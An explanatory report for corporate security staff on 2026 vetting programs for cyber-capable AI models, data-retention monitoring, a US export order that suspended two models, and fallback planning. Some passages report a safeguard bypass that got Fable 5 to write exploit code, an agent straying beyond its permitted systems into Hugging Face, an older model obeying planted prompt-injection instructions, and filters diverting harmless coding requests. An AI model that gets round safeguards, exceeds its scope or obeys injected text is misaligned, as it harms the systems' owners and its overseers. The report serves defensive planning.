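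In EY's September survey (EY, 2026), 47% of senior executives responsible for AI knew that their organization had bypassed its own governance process to deploy AI faster, according to *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026). This admission goes against the respondents' own interest, which makes it more believable. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that the sample was 202 decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion, of whom 98% had a formal AI policy and 26% admitted that they could not detect unauthorized agents. The 47% figure does not measure how often organizations bypassed governance, and a single urgent exception would count. It also misses any case the respondent never heard about.

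The FCA saw something similar in its supervisory work, though it gave no figure. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, and when problems appeared, nobody had a clear way to report them.

Slow approval is one likely cause. In the November survey, 87% of managers said AI projects need faster authorization to stay competitive, and 91% of those managers also wanted approval and control to work better. Review can be more than a formality. Of the companies in EY's sample that put deployments through a formal assurance review, 92% found problems, and the reviews changed decisions about deployment. EY sells such reviews, and companies that commission them may already suspect that something is wrong.

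## April to October 2026: labs vet the customers of their strongest models

Through 2025 labs generally sold their best models to anyone who paid, and each customer's security officer decided whether the company could use them. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not put on general sale. The model was so good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break in, that Anthropic vetted organizations individually and chose which ones could use it.

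### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks of testing with almost no human steering, the model found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let a stranger crash any machine running it just by connecting. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to gain complete control of a machine from an ordinary user's account.

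A software maker who wants to repair a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it may send a model the same request. In May Anthropic conceded that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model as capable as Mythos Preview. It therefore gave the model to defenders first, under a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers got something similar. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that attackers would do so in 6 to 12 months, when it expected many other AI companies to have models this strong.

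The project began with 11 named partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, JPMorganChase and the security firm CrowdStrike, and more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use. On 2 June it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many from sectors that had been thinly represented, such as power, water and health care. It chose organizations whose code many others depend on, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model.

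A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which stayed restricted, but with extra safeguards. When a request looks dangerous, the system can pass it to an older, weaker model. Anthropic put such cases at under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Security teams were probably overrepresented in those sessions. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, said the lab was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would be diverted too, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A US government order then took both models offline for about three weeks.

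### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI had started vetting two months before Anthropic. In February 2026 it opened Trusted Access for Cyber, which blocked fewer requests from individuals who proved their identity and gave a small set of organizations more permissive models. In April OpenAI added further tiers, the highest of which offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained for security work. Since August the program has had two levels, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorized attacks on one's own systems.

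A filter outside the model can block a request, or the model itself can refuse it. Blue relaxes the filters, while Red adds models trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each combination completed requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits together or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% with the ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI wrote and ran this test, and completing a request doesn't mean doing it well. Still, the gap is so wide that a team that needs to write exploits gains almost nothing from Blue.

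Anthropic now offers the same models at every level and varies the safeguards, whereas OpenAI reserves its specialized models for Red. According to OpenAI's overview of the program, by November the newest general-purpose models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, had their ordinary safeguards under Blue too. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates "Critical" for cybersecurity risk, requires another approval in addition to Red. Only organizations can apply for Red, and buying from OpenAI or signing a contract doesn't guarantee a place.

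OpenAI has also tightened login requirements for individual members. From June, users of the most permissive models had to adopt stronger account protection, though under OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* organizations could instead attest that their own login system resists phishing. OpenAI later made a physical security key compulsory for individuals, moving the deadline from 1 September to 1 October.

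### The three tiers of Anthropic's program

On 6 October Anthropic replaced the single level of its Cyber Verification Program with three levels and began moving Glasswing members into the highest. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. A red team is a group that attacks its own organization, with permission, to find weaknesses.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
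|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits and offensive tools | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
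| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the security work | Proof of a security program, a named team and lead, certificates or examples of work | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access still blocks |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, longer at present because of demand | None |

Some activities are prohibited at every level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Anthropic says most operators of critical infrastructure need only Defense Access, because running a power grid is different from attacking one to test it.

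An in-house red team has to document its company's security program with a current certificate, the relevant section of an annual report, or a bug bounty program that has run for at least a year. It also has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and to provide testers' certifications, published work, or a redacted report of an earlier test. Anthropic reviews applications for the Specialized tier together with the US government, so a European bank or grid operator should probably ask who will read its documents before it uploads them.

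Applicants must attest to certain security controls. Defense Access currently requires them to use a second login factor and replace API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a string of characters that a program presents to identify itself. It works for anyone who holds it, so replacing it weekly doesn't stop a thief who uses it the same day. From 15 December, Defense Access will no longer allow static or long-lived keys. Programs will instead have to prove their identity through the company's own systems to get a short-lived pass. The tier will also require phishing-resistant login, typically with a hardware key or passkey that works only on the genuine site. The two upper tiers already require this kind of login, along with background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing connections.

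In Claude Console, Anthropic's control panel for developers, every administrator of an organization takes up a seat in the upper two tiers, so an organization can exceed its cap by accident. A bank with 70 approved testers and eight administrators would use 78 seats against a limit of 75, and all its workspaces would lose the special access until it was back within the limit. Only members of the team named in the application can hold seats, so a manager cannot temporarily lend one to a colleague outside the team.

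Approval covers a company's work on its own systems. A security firm needs a separate approval to use the program for its clients, and when a company hires outside testers, the testing firm must submit its own application. A security officer who buys an annual break-in test should ask whether the supplier has both approvals.

### How a company can lose its place

Both labs reserve the right to withdraw access. Anthropic may narrow or end it at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. The contract terms OpenAI published for its program in August are broader, letting it take any action it thinks necessary to protect its services or business, including ending access without a refund. The customer is responsible for everything done with its approved credentials. If someone uses them to break the program's terms and a third party brings a claim, the customer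 must cover OpenAI's costs. The usual limits on liability do not apply, so a stolen key could cost a company far more than its subscription.

OpenAI's automated monitoring can also suspend a customer. When it detects suspicious activity above a set threshold, it may cut off access for up to seven days unless the customer persuades support to restore it sooner. If the customer labels each request with an identifier for the person who made it, OpenAI can suspend only that person. Otherwise, it may suspend the whole organization, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. Adding the identifiers is a small engineering job and seems well worth doing.

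In August several people reported that OpenAI had removed their access. In the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user wrote that an approval more than a month old had disappeared without an email or a warning. Support blamed a technical fault and told the user to reapply, but the new application was found ineligible. Others in the thread described the same experience. The reports were accurate, but they do not show that OpenAI was punishing anyone. According to its troubleshooting page, the company corrected a fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts, and regards this as its own error. The page also says that reapplying does not guarantee restored access and that the process allows no appeals.

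That wording does not make clear whether the fault had wrongly approved some people or wrongly removed people who qualified. OpenAI's statement covers individual accounts, so a company with an organization-level approval was probably unaffected. An independent researcher in the middle of a job had no remedy either way.

### Monitoring against zero data retention

Since 9 June, Anthropic has required 30 days' data retention for all models of Mythos strength, including Fable 5, so the rule also applies to ordinary business customers who had never asked for a security model. It conflicts with the zero data retention agreements that some companies already had with Anthropic.

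Anthropic says it retains data because some misuse shows up only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will get through. A system that checks each request and then discards it would miss the pattern. Anthropic says it does not train on the retained data, that only a small group of reviewers can open a conversation after its systems flag it, and that a tamper-proof log records each access.

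Earlier zero-retention agreements still hold for other models, but a customer had to give up that term to use the best public model. Forrester's description of the rule as overriding those agreements is therefore a little strong. Many of the customers Anthropic consulted understood the rule's purpose but could not comply. A company that adds a new holder of client data has to notify its clients and amend contracts. Strict rules also govern who may see legally privileged papers or drug-safety reports, and they exclude reviewers at AI labs.

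Both labs then proposed to leave the records with the customer and inspect them only with software. OpenAI previewed its version, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's rule requiring data logs. The customer stores the content, or OpenAI stores it in encrypted form and the customer holds the keys. Automated systems search for patterns across interactions. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the type and severity of the problem, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

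Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described a similar design in September. Automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic stored in the customer's own cloud account and send warnings to the customer's staff, without anyone at Anthropic needing to read the content. Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief at Wells Fargo, welcomed it in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, though the bank had helped shape the product and so was unlikely to criticize it.

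In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that until OpenAI published the technical details, nobody else could check whether its system traces patterns without staff reading anything. If the customer's own staff judge the alarms in Anthropic's design, it should work well against a stolen password or a rogue employee, but probably less well when the customer itself is the abuser.

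A customer that wants both the strongest models and control of its data had these choices in the autumn of 2026.

| Choice | Where the record sits | What it costs the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Keep zero retention and use models outside the 30-day rule | Nowhere | The strongest Anthropic models |
| Open a separate workspace with retention switched on | With the lab or the cloud provider, for 30 days | Staff must sort what may go into it |
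| Get zero retention on Fable as an eligible customer, until the new system is ready | Nowhere | The arrangement is temporary and Anthropic decides who qualifies |
| Hold the records in the company's own cloud | With the customer | Storage fees, and staff to review the warnings |

A separate workspace is the easiest option to set up, and the company's other workspaces keep their zero-retention terms. It suits work such as reviewing public code better than red teaming, because a red team's retained text may describe an unpatched flaw. Members of the Cyber Verification Program must accept retention unless Anthropic has already exempted them. OpenAI's approval for Daybreak does not include zero retention. A customer that has zero retention must set up Private Safety Processing before it can use GPT-6 Cyber.

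### What the customer still has to decide

The labs check who a customer is, but the customer is responsible for what happens after login. OpenAI tells developers that Trusted Access "doesn't configure your tools, environment, or engagement scope". The models available to approved customers are also riskier as agents than ordinary ones because they refuse less. OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards add risk from misuse and from the model's own misbehaviour.

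The security officer has to decide who gets access. Anthropic advises treating each grant like any other privileged access, with its own workspace or role, and giving the Specialized tier only to the few people whose work the Red Team tier still blocks. On Anthropic's Team plan for smaller companies, everyone in the organization gets Defense Access automatically, including salespeople. To restrict access, a company on that plan has to switch plans or keep a separate organization for its security staff.

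Next, the company has to decide which systems may be tested. This needs more care with an agent than with a human tester, because a person who notices that a server belongs to a supplier will usually stop and ask, while an agent may follow the connection, as the OpenAI models that got into Hugging Face did. So the company has to list the permitted systems and, as with any agent, enforce the list on the network. For security work, OpenAI's guidance also recommends keeping the agent away from sensitive live systems, checking each proposed action against the approved scope, and stopping if the check is unavailable.

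Anthropic requires Red Team applicants to confirm that a person with authority over the systems approves tests in advance, but the applicant's company chooses that person. The head of the red team is a poor choice because they want the test to happen. The system's owner knows what would break and when customers would notice, and so is better placed to decide. For a payment system, a sensible approval record might name the system, the permitted hours, the accounts the model may use, who can stop the test, and when permission expires.

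The company then has to store what it finds. A list of unrepaired flaws with working exploits is one of the most useful documents an intruder could steal, and a model can produce one overnight. The list should not go into the ticketing system that the whole IT department reads. One workable arrangement is to keep the exploit in a restricted store, give the repair team a plain description of the fault, and delete the exploit once someone has confirmed the repair. If the lab keeps records of the work for 30 days, it also holds a copy, which the company should list in its register of sensitive data.

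### Whether a waitlist counts as a control

If a company rates AI-run attacks as a smaller danger in its risk register because the labs' vetting should keep criminals from the strongest models, it is relying on a protection it cannot test, improve or keep in place. Anthropic widened access to its Mythos-class models three times between June and October. It expected other developers to catch up within a year and thought they might release their models without safeguards. Attackers may not need the restricted models. The person CrowdStrike linked to the hacking of South Korean banks probably used a Chinese-developed agent and Claude Code, which is on general sale.

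Vetting also fails to stop some misuse. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and someone can still steal an honest customer's credentials.

The vetting is still useful. Its conditions push customers to adopt measures that reduce their own risk, such as phishing-resistant login and short-lived keys, and a security officer can test those at any time. Restricting access also gave defenders time to fix flaws. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, which benefits everyone who updates the browser. A security officer can reasonably record in the risk register the assumption that attackers lack this ability for now, set a date to review it, and use the time until then to repair what the company can.

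### Ten thousand flaws and too few people to fix them

By 22 May Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). The lab concluded that software security was now limited by how quickly people could verify, report and repair flaws, rather than how quickly they could find them. Its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, shows where the backlog formed.

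| Stage, flaws of high or critical severity | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by outside security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Known to be repaired | 75 |

Anthropic passed some flaws on unchecked when maintainers asked for that, so the stages do not match exactly. The number of repairs is low partly because the scan was recent and maintainers normally have 90 days, and partly because some repair flaws without announcing it. But several maintainers told Anthropic they lacked capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average.

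The middle of the table matters most to a company planning its own scan. About 9% of the flaws that the model rated serious did not exist, and another 28% were real but less serious. If a company's first scan returned 500 findings rated serious and an engineer needed half a day to check each one, the checking would take 250 days, more than a working year for one person. At the same rates, it would confirm about 310 serious flaws, none of them repaired yet. The company would do better to scan one important system first, see how long the repairs take, and set the pace of scanning from that.

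Companies that own their code repair flaws faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, used it to repair more than 2,100 flaws. The product ran on Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, so it is unclear how much the restricted model adds. Anthropic says many models on general sale can already find large numbers of flaws, but they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find.

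The total of 10,000 flaws is therefore weak evidence of how much better Mythos Preview is at finding them. It had $100 million in credits and the attention of the world's largest software companies, and a search on that scale would have found many flaws with an older model. Mozilla's results do suggest a large improvement, since Mythos Preview found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox as Anthropic's previous best model had, though in a different version of the browser. A company outside the program can still start with a public model, and will probably have more findings than it can handle. But it lacks help in proving which flaws an attacker could really use, which would have told it what to repair first.

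Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to repair flaws that Mythos found, and they were still there in October, according to ITPro's *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*. Brian Moynihan, the chief executive, said the bank had spent hundreds of millions of dollars in a quarter on fixing software and on its controls against money laundering. He expects the work to shrink, since "once you patch, you don't have to patch as much". But the next, stronger model may well find new kinds of flaw in old code, which would mean more patching. The cost of patching alone isn't clear, because the bank's figure also includes the money-laundering controls.

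When suppliers issue security patches more often, their customers have more work to do. Wong (2026) reports in *FIS rolls out monthly security patches as Mythos exposes hidden flaws* that FIS, whose software moves money for banks and which tests its systems through Project Glasswing, now issues patches every month and is more than doubling its investment in cybersecurity. Banks that run the software have to test each patch against their own systems, install it when an interruption will do little harm, and be ready to reverse it. A bank that used to do this a few times a year needs enough staff and test environments to do it every month, for several suppliers at once. The announcement of a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, so a bank that is slow to install it may be in more danger after its release than before.

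### Who gets in

The most common complaint about restricted access is that it helps companies that are already strong. Axios reported in June that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The first named partners were mostly very large companies. Some of them, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access may also have given them an advantage over smaller competitors. JPMorganChase had access from the first day, while euro zone banks still had none in July.

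In April, Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, said that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). But at the time OpenAI was limiting its most permissive model to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers, though it promised to widen access later. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that defenders should have broad access that "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards", which is close to what Anthropic does.

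Anthropic defends its choice of members by saying it picked them by how many people depend on their software, so that a small company benefits when Microsoft or Cisco repairs a product it uses. It also says hundreds of thousands of organizations will eventually need such tools. In August it set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Since October, individual researchers have been able to apply for Defense Access and expect an answer in two days.

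This answers the objection for software that small companies buy. It helps less with systems they built themselves, such as a regional hospital's booking system, which no Glasswing partner will scan. The Red Team tier remains hard for them to reach because few have an in-house team with certified testers and a recognized security certificate, not because of the 75-user cap. Anthropic has a route for small testing firms, which need a year-old registration, two certified testers and a recent client reference or report. Hiring one of these firms is probably a small company's most realistic way to get access.

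Unequal staffing will be harder to fix than unequal access. A company with two IT staff can get Defense Access within days, but it cannot hire 1,000 contractors, and it has to install the same monthly patches as everyone else.

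## June 2026: a government order takes two models offline

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic's customers lost access to Claude Fable 5, which had been on public sale for three days, and to the restricted Claude Mythos 5. The cause was a letter from the US Commerce Department, not a breach or technical fault. Customers could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it four days later.

### A voluntary review, then a compulsory letter

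Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to help decide whether a model is strong enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and help the government choose those partners. The review therefore comes before any outside partner gets the model, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. A draft from May allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

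The order adds that nothing in its section on model releases authorizes a mandatory license, but this limits only that section. Under export control rules that predate the order, the Commerce Department can notify a single company by private letter that it now needs a license for a particular export. A security officer who read the order's statement in early June could reasonably have concluded from it that Washington would not block a model.

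Anthropic received such a letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. It required a license before any "foreign person" anywhere could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply (Nusca, 2026, *U.S. cybersecurity leaders to White House*). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer that evening. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

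### The reason given and the objections

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The worry was serious in principle, because a general way around the safeguards would have given the public Mythos 5's hacking ability.

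Anthropic replied on the day of the order that the bypass was narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the bypass essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and complained that the government had provided only verbal evidence. In Anthropic's later tests, weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

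Two days after the order, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and other security leaders sent an open letter asking the government to lift it, as SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable* reported. More than 125 people had signed by 16 June, among them the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" and that models still on sale, including Chinese ones, could reproduce the behaviour that alarmed officials. Other signatories worked at companies such as Adobe, Zoom and Google, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Many signatories use these models or build products on them, so they had an interest in getting the order lifted.

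The public evidence on the bypass favours Anthropic, though most of it comes from Anthropic. It is less clear that officials were wrong to act first. Nobody can tell within hours whether a reported bypass is narrow or general, and the joint review with Anthropic took two weeks. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to.

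On 26 June the department let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Customers who bought it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer.

Fable 5 came back with a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. It also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and passes them to Opus 4.8. A company that had tested Fable 5 in June therefore needed to test it again in July.

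### Why it could happen again

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also never treated remote use of a model as an export. Under three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, using software over the internet is not an export if no source code or technology is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly notes that a user gets answers but never sees the model's weights or code. The department's best reply is probably that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers.

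No court has decided whether using a model counts as an export. Legion LegalTech, a startup with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June but dropped the case when access returned. A rule the department issued in November restricts remote use of advanced chips and removes an earlier control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule does not settle the question either.

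The government can also restrict a model without sending such a letter. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that in late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI complied, and the department cleared the models for general release on 9 July. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part in the voluntary review. The later argument over voluntary arrangements is partly about remarks like this one.

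Two restrictions in one month are too few to estimate how often this will happen. But both applied to new, top-of-the-range models while the same labs' older models stayed on sale, which is useful for planning.

### When nationality decides who can log in

Under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of a few protected groups such as refugees. An engineer in Texas on a work visa is a foreign person. Giving that engineer controlled technology is a "deemed export", which the law treats as a shipment to the engineer's home country. At a company based in Europe, almost all employees are foreign persons.

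In June, nobody outside Anthropic had to check employees' nationality, because the lab switched off the models for everyone. A lab that can check nationality might instead leave a model on for only some employees, or require its customers to do the checking. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the duty could also cover indirect use. A foreign employee who never opens the model may still use an internal tool or an agent that sends requests to it.

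Few security officers' access systems record users' nationality, and collecting it carelessly could break privacy or employment law. It seems better to agree in advance with the legal and personnel departments on how they would produce a list of users by nationality, and to make the list only if an order requires it. The security officer can also check that no essential process depends on one person who might lose access. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that a blunt restriction could slow patching and push teams toward less visible workarounds.

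The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Britain, despite being a US ally, asked for an exemption and did not get one, and that British hospitals and financial firms lost tools they had built on Fable 5. In August the UK government commissioned an urgent review of the risk of losing access to advanced US models.

### Finding out what depends on which model

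Continuity planning means deciding in advance how the business will keep running when something it relies on stops. For AI models, it starts with an inventory of the ones the business uses. Infosecurity Magazine's *What the Recent Restrictions on Anthropic Mean for Organizations* sensibly argues that a company should take this inventory before it buys a backup, because otherwise it doesn't know what it needs to replace.

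Many companies already keep a register of approved AI tools, but that is not enough to plan for an outage. The register might list only "Claude", while the plan has to show that the claims department's summarizer uses Fable 5 and the customer chatbot uses an older model. A useful entry names the task, the exact model, the person responsible, the longest interruption the business can tolerate, and what staff will do instead.

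A company may not know which models it depends on. Software often calls a model by an alias, a general name such as "latest" that the lab points at whichever model is newest. A company whose software uses an alias may have moved to Fable 5 on 9 June without anyone deciding to. Suppliers' products may also contain a model, so the company has to ask its suppliers. Greenberg Traurig also advises companies to check whether a supplier would keep sending requests to a suspended model unless the customer steps in, and to record when access stopped and what replaced the model.

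Some items on the list don't need a fallback. Johnny Yu, of the market research firm IDC, says in ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* that AI usually speeds up an application and is seldom the core of it. For many tasks the right plan is a page of instructions for doing the work by hand, which also gives employees an alternative to pasting the work into a public chatbot that is still running.

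### A gateway and a substitute that is already approved

If 30 internal programs each connect directly to one lab, replacing the model means changing 30 programs. A gateway is software that sits between the programs and the labs. Each program sends its request to the gateway, where a single setting determines which model receives it. The gateway can also store the labs' API keys, record requests, and block certain data from being sent to certain suppliers.

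Changing the model setting is easy, but a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another, and models differ in how they call tools and how much text they accept. Conversations in progress don't carry over. Automatic switching can also break a promise if the gateway sends client files to a lab whose contract doesn't cover them. Companies therefore have to set which data each supplier may receive, and some tasks should stop during an outage.

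A substitute model needs approval before an emergency, including a security review, a signed contract and agreed data terms. These steps can easily take longer than the June suspension lasted. Greenberg Traurig notes that even switching to another model from the same lab may require a company to review its customer commitments, validation procedures and sector rules again.

Which substitute to choose depends on the failure the company has in mind.

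- An older model from the same lab would have been enough in June, and needs no new contract.
- A second lab is necessary if the first one goes bankrupt, suffers a serious breach or has a general outage. In 2024 the Los Angeles school district lost its chatbot within months of launch because the company that built it collapsed, as IT Brew's *What can IT pros do if an AI vendor disappears?* recounts.
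- An open-weight model on the company's own machines keeps running whatever happens to the labs, but the company has to maintain the machines, and the model will usually be weaker.

Two American labs' models may also go down at the same time. In early September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping outages that lasted two to three hours, so a company that used any two of them as backups for each other might have had no model at all.

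### Testing the substitute

Until a company tests its fallback model, it is mostly guessing that the model will work. One practical test uses about 200 past tasks with known correct answers. Staff agree on a pass mark, then run the tasks through both the usual model and the fallback and compare the results. Models can answer the same question differently each time, so important tasks should run more than once.

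If a model gets 90% of 200 tasks right, its true rate could plausibly be from about 86% to 94%. A test this size would detect a substitute that gets only 75% right, but could not distinguish one at 90% from one at 88%. It also helps to check which tasks failed, since a substitute that does well on average may be useless for contracts in Polish.

The company should repeat the test whenever either model changes, and perhaps every quarter even if neither does. Better still, it could run a live drill by sending real work to the substitute for a morning and watching what happens. Such drills tend to reveal problems like an expired key or a forgotten program that still calls the lab directly.

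### What a contract can secure

Legion said in its lawsuit that it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It lost access anyway, and sued the government rather than Anthropic. A contract cannot oblige a lab to break the law. Many commercial contracts also excuse a supplier when a government prevents it from performing, though the terms can still determine who bears the cost.

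| Term | If the lab withdraws a model by choice | If a government orders it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A fixed period, such as 90 days | Prompt notice, as soon as the lab may lawfully give it |
| Continued service | The lab can promise to run the model until a set date | No promise will hold |
| Money | Refund of prepaid fees, and a right to leave without penalty | The same, if the clause expressly covers government orders |
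| Replacement | No change of model without the customer's consent | The same |
| The customer's data and settings | A right to export them | The same, unless the order also covers them |

The payment clause deserves the most attention. A customer that has committed to spend €1 million a year with a lab may still owe the money while the only model it wanted is offline. The contract should let the customer pause the commitment or spend it on other models. A small customer on standard terms will probably get no such concessions, and has more to gain from testing a substitute model than from negotiating.

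The company's promises to its own clients need the same scrutiny. If it guarantees an answer within 24 hours and relies on a model to produce it, clients can claim compensation for a missed deadline whether or not the company can recover anything from the lab.

### An invented example: three weeks without the claims assistant

An insurer receives 2,000 claims a week. A model drafts an assessment of each claim, and a handler takes an hour to check and finish it, which fills a 40-hour week for 50 handlers. Without the model, each claim takes two hours, so the same staff finish 1,000 a week and the other 1,000 join a backlog. Each claim in the backlog later costs €100, of which €60 is for an hour's overtime and €40 is for complaints and late payment.

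A claim takes 72 minutes with a tested substitute, which makes somewhat more mistakes. The handlers finish 1,667 claims a week, so the backlog after three weeks is 1,000 claims instead of 3,000. If the insurer has approved a substitute but never tested it, we can assume it loses the first week to rewriting prompts.

Keeping a second lab ready costs €64,000 a year: €20,000 for the gateway, €12,000 for the supplier's minimum fee, €8,000 for the annual security and contract review, and €24,000 for four quality tests that each take 100 hours of handlers' time. An older model from the same lab needs only the tests.

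| Preparation | Yearly cost | Cost of three weeks without the one model | Cost of three weeks without the whole lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €300,000 | €300,000 |
| Second lab, approved but untested | €40,000 | €166,700 | €166,700 |
| Second lab, tested | €64,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Older model from the same lab, tested | €24,000 | €100,000 | €300,000 |

A tested second lab saves €200,000 per outage, so it pays for itself if such an outage happens about once every three years. The older model pays for itself if one happens once every eight years, as long as the lab itself stays up. Nobody knows the real frequency, but a three-week outage every three years is a lot to assume, and on these figures many insurers would sensibly choose the older model.

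The answer depends on how much a stoppage would cost. If the model screened payments for fraud and nobody could do that by hand, a day without it might cost €100,000, and the second lab would be worth paying for even if the insurer needed it only once in 30 years.

### When a second supplier does more harm than good

Each extra supplier is another company that holds the insurer's data, another set of keys to protect and another contract to review every year. The gateway adds another risk because it holds the keys for every lab and handles every request. An intruder who takes it over gets all the keys and can read the requests, and if it fails, the insurer cannot reach any model.

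The substitute may also be easier to attack. Without CaMeL's protection, the older GPT-4.1 obeyed many of the planted instructions that GPT-5.5 ignored. A reasonably safe agent could therefore become easy to steer when the gateway switches it to another model. Agents that can make payments, delete data or send messages should lose those permissions while they run on a substitute, unless the company has tested the substitute against attacks as well as for quality.

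These objections are convincing when people can do the work by hand for a few weeks, when the data is so sensitive that sharing it with even one more supplier matters, or when the security team is too small to watch two suppliers properly. A firm with two IT staff is probably safer with one well-managed lab, an older model as backup and a manual procedure.

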